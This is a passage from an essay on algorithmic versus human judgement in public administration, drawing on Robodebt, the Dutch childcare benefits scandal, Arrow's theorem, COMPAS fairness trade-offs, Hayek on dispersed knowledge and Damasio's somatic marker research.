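Australia's Robodebt scheme is the usual example of how a rigid calculation can harm people on benefits. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated system to find and recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains the procedure. The system took a person's wages from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they did not explain it sufficiently, the system recorded a debt.

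Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. A year has 26 fortnights, so she earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 and nothing in the other 13. From January she claims a benefit and correctly reports that she has no income. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and calculates her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she reported no income.

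The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Suppose, using invented rates for simplicity, that she received A$500 a fortnight and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut it by half of A$900, or A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, although she was entitled to every dollar she received.

Averaging gets her yearly income right, but it puts her income A$1,000 too low in each fortnight of the first half of the year and A$1,000 too high in each fortnight of the second. These errors cancel out over the year but not in the debt, because she was on benefits only in the second half. The method would have been accurate for someone with a steady wage, but few recipients had one. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, under 3 per cent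 of people on youth payments and about 5 per cent of people on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a financial year. Of those with variable incomes, more than 80 per cent had periods in which their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their own average. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Peter Whiteford recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" when he warned about the method in 2017. He later analysed the data for the Royal Commission.

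The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It took money out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.) The government first settled a class action for about A$112 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which a judge approved in June 2026. The settlement includes compensation for people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, where the debt had contributed to the death. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

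Robodebt is a poor illustration of Aristotle's argument, though, because the law was not too general. The statute based the benefit on income in each fortnight, which would have given the right answer for the woman in the example, but officials replaced this with a cruder calculation. The fault therefore lay with them and not in the nature of human affairs. Correcting it did not require equity, only applying the law as written.

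Averaging had not always done such harm. Before Robodebt, officials used it "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that suggested it would be reliable, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In those cases an official had some reason to believe that the person's income was steady. Robodebt kept averaging incomes but dropped this check. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that, during one phase of the scheme, there was no meaningful human intervention in calculating the debts or notifying people of them. An official who saw in a woman's file that her wages came from a single employer might well have asked when the job ended.

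But people did exercise judgement elsewhere in the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who reviewed individual debts, repeatedly rejected averaging. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and in February 2015 a note to ministers said that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Senior officials had the authority to stop the scheme but kept it going for years.

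How much ministers and senior officials knew is still not fully settled. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then brought thousands of documents to light, and the claimants added an allegation that certain officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The parties settled before a court could try that allegation.

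The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to have an automated decision reviewed, a plain explanation of how the system works, and access to its rules for independent experts. It also recommended that managers consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, and that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. These recommendations are more varied than the summary a lawyer gave in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*: "There should have been a human in the loop". They would leave much of the calculation to machines and put people where they could discover its errors.

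### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges handled many of the cases themselves, and the harm was still enormous. The Dutch state pays working parents a benefit towards childcare, and the parents pay the rest. For years, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit if parents could not show that they had paid their full share.

Suppose childcare costs €11,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents owe €1,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €900 of their share. Under a proportionate rule, they would repay about €100, or perhaps lose a tenth of the benefit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed the full €10,000, which many families could not repay.

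A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It criticised the tax office, but also parliament, for passing legislation that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts, for upholding the harsh approach for years. Officials had maintained that the law gave them no choice. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed with them until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could take account of what parents had actually paid.

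The tax office also used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator in this model. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame the model for the whole scandal. They write that it wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud, and that the state took more than 2,000 children into care. They date this to 2021, when the government resigned, but most of the harm happened earlier. Official counts of victims have changed, and researchers disagree about how many of the children would have gone into care even without the debts.

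The model affected which families suffered, and the recovery rule largely determined how badly. If the tax office had chosen families for checks by lottery, it would not have singled out foreigners, but any family with a gap in its paperwork could still have faced a ruinous bill. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount in doubt, it would still have discriminated, which is a serious wrong, but a check would seldom have ruined anyone. A team of fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, before examining each family's case, so some families did not need a high score to get into trouble.

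Having humans make the decisions was not a safeguard by itself. Officials checked the files and rejected objections, and judges dismissed appeals. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. If the Council of State's later reading of the law was correct, officials had some discretion all along but did not use it.

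Wider discretion would probably have helped some parents, such as those whose official could see they had made an honest mistake. But it might have hurt others. The Dutch policy hardened after a public outcry in 2013 over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and an official influenced by that outcry might have been lenient with people who seemed respectable and severe with people who had foreign names. An explicit rule that parents only have to repay the part of the benefit they can't account for would have protected all of them.

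These two cases also weaken the argument of the *Politics*, because law is free of passion only if the people who write it are calm. Before Robodebt, Australia's minister for social services, Scott Morrison, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission wrote that officials conceived the scheme in that climate. One official's suspicion of claimants harms the people whose files she handles, but suspicion built into a rule affects everyone the rule covers, even if the official who applies it feels no hostility.

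Better calculations could have prevented both scandals, using fortnightly wages in one case and a proportionate repayment in the other. The scandals are therefore weak evidence that rules *must* go wrong, but they better support Aristotle's remedy, because when a rule is wrong and nobody with authority will correct it, the same mistake happens hundreds of thousands of times.

### Whether learned models escape the objection

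Dividing a year's wages by 26 is primitive, and defenders of newer systems can say that Plato and Aristotle were criticising something equally primitive, laws short enough for citizens to read and remember. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to many examples, and it need not follow any short written rule. It is rather like the masons' strip of lead, in that it can take in thousands of facts about a claimant and weigh each one in light of the others, so that eleven days' delay counts for much in one case and little in another.

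The reply refutes part of the old argument. Plato's trainer gave everyone the same exercises because he could not attend to each pupil, but a program could guide each person individually throughout his life. If a law goes wrong because it is based on only two dates, a model that also takes into account illness, distance, past conduct and the hospital's letter will go wrong less often. Aristotle was right that no one can list all the exceptions beforehand, but a model can learn many of them from examples.

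Other parts of Aristotle's argument still apply. His lawgiver failed to provide for a case because he had not thought of it, and a model can have a similar gap when its data contain nothing like the case. Ten thousand past claims may include hundreds with hospital letters but none from a town evacuated because of a wildfire. The model will still produce an answer for a claimant from that town. It may refuse her because her file most resembles that of an ordinary late applicant without a letter.

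Average accuracy is almost no guide to how a program treats such people. If one claim in 5,000 is unlike anything in the data, a program that gets every one of them wrong loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, but in a million claims it fails 200 people. Engineers can't easily measure how it will do on the next strange case either, because they have no similar cases to test it on. A clerk has never seen an evacuated town, but she can ask what the deadline is for. A language model may also be able to identify the deadline's purpose, since its training data includes a good deal about wildfires and why deadlines exist. It is less certain how far the model would let that purpose override the rule's wording. In experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, a model followed precedent more strictly than human judges did.

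This remaining objection is valid but limited. If the program decides seven more ordinary claims in every hundred correctly, it would be strange to give up the program for the sake of one claim in 5,000. It would make more sense to keep it and give people like the evacuated claimant a way to reach somebody who can overrule it.

Missing facts are a more common problem. Two people who each earned A$26,000, one steadily and the other in half a year, look the same in a record of annual totals. Any procedure that uses only the total must treat them alike, however sophisticated. With more columns, such as the type of employer, a model could estimate how likely each was to have worked all year, but the law requires knowing what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight. The only remedy is to get that person's payslips. The few bail judges who beat the program may also have done so by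 considering facts that it did not use.

An AI agent could write to the employer or ask the claimant for a payslip, and a clerk with a heavy caseload may do neither. Aristotle's argument therefore holds here only as an objection to deciding from the file alone, which applies to clerks and AI agents alike. Whoever decides must still notice that something is missing, and that is hard when the file looks complete. Robodebt files looked complete because they had an income figure for every fortnight.

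A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Equity means deciding as the lawgiver would have wanted, whereas a model trained on old decisions learns what officials did. Trained on Dutch childcare cases from before 2019, it would have learned to reclaim everything, and a high accuracy score would have meant that it did so reliably. A model fitted to past cases is like the note that Plato's returning doctor had left behind, and it stays out of date until somebody retrains it. Engineers can retrain a model more often than parliaments pass laws, but they have to realise that conditions have changed.

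Flexibility has drawbacks too. If the statute sets a thirty-day limit with no exceptions, accepting a claim on day 41 is unlawful, however sensible the result. If the statute does allow exceptions, claimants can no longer work out from a calendar whether they will succeed. Using a learned model sacrifices some of the predictability that Weber valued in bureaucracy to fit individual cases better. Human equity also makes decisions less predictable, though a clerk who makes exceptions at least starts from a rule that everybody can read.

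One compromise is to let a model handle ordinary claims and send a person any that look unlike its training data. This will catch some unusual cases, but not the claimant whose file looks ordinary because the important fact isn't in it. She would have to come forward herself. Robodebt relied on people to do this by asking them to explain the difference between two figures, and the government still recovered money from nearly nine in ten of the people it had given unlawful debts. Many were poor or ill, or no longer had payslips from years before.

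## Whether a society's goals and knowledge can be put into a calculation

A calculation needs someone to supply its inputs and its goal. In the cases so far, this looked manageable. The law specified what bail judges should consider, and the wages missing from the Robodebt files were recorded on payslips. It is harder for a whole society, because its members want many things that conflict, and much of what a government would need to know is spread among millions of people, some of whom could not put it into words. Critics have used each of these problems to argue that even a perfect calculator could not govern well.

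### Values without a common unit

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many basic human values, that they often conflict, and that no master value contains all the others. This view, now known as value pluralism, still allows that some opinions are better than others. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he rejected the old belief that all good things must fit together in the end, which he thought tempted rulers to coerce people in the name of reason. Berlin thought that liberty and equality both have real value, so giving up some of either is a loss even when it is right to do so.

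A benefits office faces conflicts between its goals every day. Faster payments mean more mistakes, and checks on bank accounts catch fraud but invade privacy. A program meant to find the best policy needs numbers for weighing these harms against each other, such as how many days of delay are as bad as one wrong refusal.

Berlin called some values incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that his statements of pluralism contain many ambiguities. In particular, the claim that values have no common unit is easily confused with the claim that nobody can compare them. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, accused the political philosopher John Gray of reading Berlin as making the second claim. Parfit thought that two works of art can be in the same league without either being better and without being exactly equal, a relation he called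 imprecise equality.

Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two reforms. It can prevent 100 false debts a year or stop inspecting the bank accounts of 10,000 claimants. Many people would say that neither reform is clearly better. The reforms are not exactly equal, though. If they were, preventing 101 false debts would be better than the privacy reform, but someone who could not choose before will probably still be unable to. They are still comparable, because preventing 50,000 false debts would plainly be better than the privacy reform and preventing one would plainly be worse. If the values were incomparable, there would be no answer even in those extreme cases.

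If values are only hard to compare, pluralism is only a limited obstacle to calculation. Engineers can run the program with a high and a low exchange rate between values. Where both rates give the same answer, nobody needs to know the exact rate, and where they differ, the engineers can leave the choice to a minister or a parliament. If values are incomparable, no rate is better than another, but then the minister's choice is no better justified than the program's. Pluralism therefore doesn't show that people would weigh values more wisely than machines, though it does refute the claim that a program discovered the right rate, since somebody chose the exact figure.

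### Adding up what people want

Citizens could make that choice themselves, by stating their priorities and letting a computer combine them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet found a problem with this. Suppose that three citizens rank what the benefits office should care about most:

| Citizen | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | speed | accuracy | privacy |
| Ben | accuracy | privacy | speed |
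| Cara | privacy | speed | accuracy |

Ana and Cara prefer speed to accuracy, so speed wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer accuracy to privacy, so accuracy wins by the same margin. But Ben and Cara prefer privacy to speed, so privacy beats speed. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each citizen's ranking is consistent.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the chair starts with speed against accuracy, speed wins and then loses to privacy. If she starts with accuracy against privacy, accuracy wins and then loses to speed. If she starts with privacy against speed, privacy wins and then loses to accuracy.

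The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. In the usual modern version of his theorem, the rule has to meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
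- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

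One standard proof uses Condorcet's rankings again. A group is decisive if society adopts any preference that all its members share. By the second condition, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split in two. If one part has Ana's ranking, the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Cara's, then both parts prefer accuracy to privacy, so society does too. If society also ranks accuracy above speed, Ben's part has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, speed is at least level with accuracy, which is above privacy, so society ranks speed above privacy, and only Ana's part wanted that. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed alone on one pair of options. A further step, which uses the second and third conditions, shows that such a group is decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person,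 who is a dictator.

Real voting rules fail one of the conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the example of the three citizens shows. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second avoids cycles but fails the third. Suppose three people rank accuracy first, speed second and privacy third, and two people rank speed first, privacy second and accuracy third. Speed wins by 7 points to accuracy's 6. If the last two people move privacy to the bottom, accuracy gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed how they rank speed against accuracy.

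Majority voting works well when the options lie along a line, such as from less to more spending, and each person likes options less the further they are from his or her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that voting is meaningless or that cycles happen often. It assumes that the voting rule uses only people's rankings of the options. If Ana cares passionately and Ben barely cares, a rule that could measure this might add up the strengths of their preferences, but someone would have to decide that one unit of Ana's concern equals one unit of Ben's.

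A better computer would not resolve the cycle, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of what each citizen wants. A human parliament has the same problem, so Arrow's theorem favours neither human nor machine government. It does count against the hope that a government could derive its goals from the public's preferences without making any contestable choices of its own. The theorem also applies to a single official who judges policies by several standards. If she can only rank the policies by each of three standards, the standards take the place of the voters.

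### A conflict inside a risk score

The same difficulty appears in programs with a single, modest task. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts consult, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

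Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an equation that links four quantities, each of which one can calculate separately for any group of defendants:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend.
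- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the score had rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the score had rated high-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group half reoffend, so p is 0.5. The score correctly rates 350 of those 500 people high-risk, because the FNR is 0.3. Because the PPV is 0.7, those 350 are 70 per cent of everyone rated high-risk, so the score rates 500 people high-risk in total, and 150 of them will not reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30 per cent.

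In the second group only 200 people reoffend, so p is 0.2. The score rates 200 people high-risk, of whom 140 reoffend and 60 do not. Those 60 are 7.5 per cent of the 800 people who do not reoffend. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get the damaging label in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both.

Engineers could instead equalise the error rates, for example by keeping the false negative rate at 30 per cent and setting the false positive rate at 15 per cent for both groups. In the first group, 425 people would be rated high-risk, and 350 of them (82 per cent) would reoffend. In the second, 260 would be rated high-risk, and 140 of them (54 per cent) would reoffend. A judge who treated everyone rated high-risk the same way would then overlook a large difference in risk between the groups.

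Unless two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no score can have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. In the records of 6,150 people in Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS, whose predictions were imperfect, had to fail at least one of these tests.

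Better prediction reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates in the two imaginary groups would be 5 per cent and 1.25 per cent. The ratio is still four to one, but the gap has fallen from 22.5 percentage points to less than 4. Better data might also change the base rates. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded difference is larger than the real one.

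Someone must still choose which equality matters, and the choice depends partly on what happens to people rated high-risk. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives them a longer penalty. If the penalty is twelve months longer, harmless people in the first imaginary group spend an average of 2.7 months more under penalty than those in the second, because 22.5 per cent of twelve is 2.7. She notes that courts use some other scores to decide who gets help. In those cases, a person wrongly flagged may benefit, and the people with most reason to complain may be those the score missed.

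The choice of cut-off is just as contestable. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk, and some critics preferred 7. Chouldechova found a large imbalance in errors at both. A higher cut-off puts the high-risk label on fewer people who would not reoffend but misses more who do, so the right one depends on how much worse it is to miss a reoffender than to label someone wrongly. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, and she writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". The ratio is Berlin's missing exchange rate, and a court that picks a cut-off adopts some value for it even if nobody writes it down.

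Defenders of calculation can fairly reply that human officials face the same conflict and hide it. The equation holds for any method of sorting people, including a judge's instinct. If the base rates of two groups differ, a judge who is equally reliable about both when she calls someone dangerous must have different error rates for the two. She has probably never worked out her false positive rate, and nobody can rerun her judgements on last year's cases with a different cut-off. With a program, a legislature can see the figures for each option and vote on which to use.

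This is an advantage only if somebody publishes the figures. A program also applies one view of fairness to every case, whereas judges who disagree about fairness leave the matter unsettled. Coglianese expected automation to push legislators to state their goals more clearly, but three legislators who would all vote for "good cause" might rank its possible definitions the way Ana, Ben and Cara do, and so be unable to choose one.

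### Whether calculation can replace judgement at all

Weizenbaum feared that calculation was replacing judgement. The philosopher Daniel Stader argues in *Algorithms Don't Have a Future* (2024) that calculation cannot replace judgement, because it depends on judgement for its meaning and purpose. Someone could describe every step of a traffic light's operation without saying what it is for. A cook can judge how much a dash of salt is, but whoever programs a baking machine has to decide in advance how much salt to add, when and where. Similarly, when an algorithm scores the risk of reoffending, people have to decide what counts as reoffending and which records to use, and then interpret a score of 7 as a reason to act.

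Stader says that these earlier judgements become fixed in the program, so its output works like a prejudice, in the old sense of a judgement made beforehand. Nobody could get through a day without prejudgements, so he doesn't mean this as an insult. But people can revise theirs when they notice that the situation has changed, whereas he thinks a program only runs again within the framework set by its designers and data. He therefore wants designers to disclose the judgements and data behind a system, which he considers more important than the technical details.

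Lindia (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Past*, replies that full transparency may be impossible because there are at least two kinds of prejudice to disclose, those of the programmer and those in the examples the program learned from. Even if a programmer lists all the assumptions she is aware of, nobody can list every assumption behind ten thousand old decisions.

The dispute over cut-offs supports Stader, because neither Northpointe nor ProPublica could have calculated how bad a false positive is. But his conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds. When a ministry replaces its clerks with a program, the program's designers still exercise judgement, but nobody judges individual claims, such as that of the woman who filed on day 41. Stader's contrast also suits some systems better than others. An AI agent that can ask for a missing payslip, or point out that a deadline makes no sense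 for someone in hospital, is not confined to its initial inputs. People still have to decide what such an agent is for, but unlike the designer of the baking machine, they don't have to settle every detail in advance.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Even a society that agreed completely about its goals would need to know how to reach them. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that no central authority could know enough. He was arguing against socialist economists, above all Oskar Lange of Poland, who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices for producers to follow.

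Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants that if one mind had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But that information exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. Some of it is scientific knowledge, which experts might gather, but some is what Hayek calls knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is idle this week or that one of his workers has a skill another workshop could use.

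Hayek argues that such knowledge cannot be passed to central planners as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. National totals look stable only because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in the same day. A planner who sees only the totals may think little is changing.

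Decisions should therefore be left to the person on the spot, but that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek argues that prices provide this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know what happened. They don't need to know, because they can tell from the price how scarce tin has become.

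Only half of this argument applies to most of what governments do. Tax audits and disability benefits have no market price, so a local official has no signal of how her decisions fit with those made elsewhere. Hayek's essay gives a reason to let her decide, but it doesn't explain how a thousand officials could coordinate without the rules and reports he distrusted.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

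The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott was interested in knowledge that its owner cannot report at all, unlike Hayek's shipper, who could tell a planner about the half-empty steamer if asked at the right moment. His 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics* distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can state in rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and is learned through practice with others. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but a good cook also knows from practice when the dough feels right. Oakeshott thought that every skilled activity, including politics, needs both kinds, and that rationalists wrongly believe only technical knowledge is knowledge.

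In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott argues that states simplify the societies they rule so that officials can measure, tax and manage them. His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony assessed woodland by how much timber it would yield. They then cleared mixed forest and planted single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows that were easy to count and cut. The first crop did very well, but the second, decades later, often did badly because the clearing had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of plants that kept the soil fertile. Peasants also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal herbs, which the foresters' accounts had never included.

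The foresters missed some local facts, but their worse mistake was changing the forest to match their records. Governments can do the same to people. If a benefits program accepts only hospital letters as proof of illness, claimants will learn to get hospital letters, and people nursed at home by a relative will look healthy. In software trained on the resulting files, the letters will appear to predict real illness very well, because the files count only people with letters as ill.

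Scott thought some simplification was useful. Uniform weights and measures made it harder for a landlord to demand rent in a bigger basket than the one he used when he paid others, and a state can't vaccinate people it has no record of. In his account, the great disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required leaders with extreme confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. His evidence is therefore mainly about measurement combined with unchecked power, and is less relevant to a tax office whose decisions people can appeal.

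### Computers and the planned economy

Lange had answered the planning problem in the 1930s with trial and error. A planning board would announce prices, then raise the price of any good in shortage and lower the price of any good in surplus. Suppose that at a price of P people want to buy 100 − 2P tonnes of tin and mines supply 10 + P. At a price of 20, buyers want 60 tonnes and mines supply 30, so the board raises the price. At 40, buyers want 20 tonnes and mines supply 50, so it lowers the price. At 30, buyers want the same 40 tonnes that mines supply, so the board keeps that price.

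Nearly thirty years later, Lange wrote that his task had become much simpler. He thought a computer could solve the equations for the whole economy in less than a second, and that the market was a slow computing device from before electronics. He admitted that some economies might be too complicated for any computer, and that shops were already an established way to distribute consumer goods. But he considered markets poor guides to long-term investment, because prices reflect current conditions that a large investment would change.

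Lange's proposal to use a computer addresses only the objection that the equations are too hard to solve. Anyone can find that 100 − 2P equals 10 + P when P is 30, but Hayek objected that nobody knows the 100, the 2 and the 10, and that they may be different next week. Lange's older method was a better reply, because a board that adjusts prices by trial and error doesn't need those numbers. It learns from what people buy and sell.

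Machine learning has reopened the debate because it can estimate such numbers from enormous records of what people do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI would weaken Hayek's case by turning more local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and by letting that office process far more data at once. This local knowledge would include skills that models learn from recordings of experts at work.

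They set this out in a model of a firm with a head office and several local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. If a manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood cannot leave her head, the firm does better when she owns the café, because she then has more reason to learn what her customers like. This is a version of Hayek's conclusion. If the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be better in their model when

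λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of managers, and K is the number of cafés whose information the head office can process. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could realise alone. With ten cafés and an α of 0.5, λ has to be above about 8 if the head office can process information from only two cafés, which is a demanding condition. If it can process information from all ten, a λ of just over 1.6 is enough.

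Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to firms that have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

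These examples show that some of Hayek's local knowledge was easier to transmit than he thought. Walmart's tills record what each shop sells and when, without lumping the shops together. But Walmart plans inside a market. It can look up the price of wheat or of a lorry driver's time, and if it plans badly, its customers go elsewhere. A planner for the whole economy would have no market prices to look up and no competitors to lose customers to. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about socialism. He adds that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local businesses. Much of what makes a chain successful, such as its skill in marketing, is at headquarters, and AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasts that only a large company could once afford.

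Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may do worse in rare situations and with unusual tastes, where there are few examples to learn from. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, which is plausible. Oakeshott's claim about practical knowledge can also be tested. If a robot trained on recordings of cooks bakes bread as well as they do, practical knowledge can be transferred even though nobody has managed to state it in rules, though Oakeshott would still be right that a cookery book is not enough.

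Records cannot contain knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In 1990, nobody knew what people would pay for a smartphone, including the people who would later buy one. Hayek later argued that people discover such things through competition, because rivals try out different products and most of the products fail. A planner could run experiments too, and a powerful AI might run many, but either would have to let some of its own plans fail in public and give people a reason to propose ideas it had rejected. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, observes that planned economies have usually been worse than markets at reacting to change and innovating. He thinks AI could in theory make planning work, but that even well-meant centralisation would have economic and political drawbacks.

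People may also have reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves. A factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's output will not reveal how much the factory could produce. More sensors would make this harder to hide, but filling the gaps in knowledge through surveillance brings back the conflict between values. A ministry that linked its files to hospital records would know by day 6 that the woman with the late claim was ill, and could extend her deadline without a letter. To do this for everyone, it would also have to see who had been admitted after a miscarriage or an overdose. Two citizens could agree on how many late claims the link would save and still disagree about whether to allow it.

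## What emotion contributes to a decision, and how it misleads

People often judge how bad it would be for a ministry to know about a miscarriage or an overdose by imagining it and noticing how they feel. Nobody can learn this from a file alone. Weber wanted officials to keep such feelings out of their work. A machine without emotion has an advantage over a clerk if emotion only disturbs decisions, but it may need a substitute if people need emotion to decide well.

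### Patients who could reason but decided badly

The best-known scientific case for emotion comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, then at the University of Iowa. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a businessman he called Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour from behind Elliot's forehead, along with damaged tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

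Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language. When Damasio's team described awkward social situations to him, he could list sensible responses and predict their consequences. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business with a disreputable partner, and went through two divorces. He recounted all this calmly, and said that pictures of burning houses and drowning people no longer moved him. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

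Damasio concluded that such patients choose badly because no option feels better or worse to them than any other. But one injury can damage two abilities, so Elliot's loss of feeling may not have caused his inability to plan. Damasio still needed to show that feelings guide choices.

His explanation of how they do so is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial cortex links that reaction to the kind of situation that produced it. When a similar situation comes up, the brain brings back the bodily state, or only simulates it, and the resulting unease marks the option as bad before the person has worked out why. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on the subject, compares these markers to gut feelings. A clerk who once refused a late claim and later heard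 that the claimant had lost her flat may feel uneasy at a similar letter and reread it. Damasio thought that such feelings help reasoning, by shortening the list of options, but do not replace it.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, working with Damasio, designed a card game to test this idea. The player draws a hundred cards from four decks, without knowing what the decks contain or when the game will end. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs, which repeat every ten cards:

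| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | five, of 150 to 350 each | −250 |
| B | 100 | one, of 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | five, of 50 each | +250 |
| D | 50 | one, of 250 | +250 |

Decks A and B look attractive because they pay twice as much as C and D, but anyone who keeps drawing from them loses money. In Bechara's studies, healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B.

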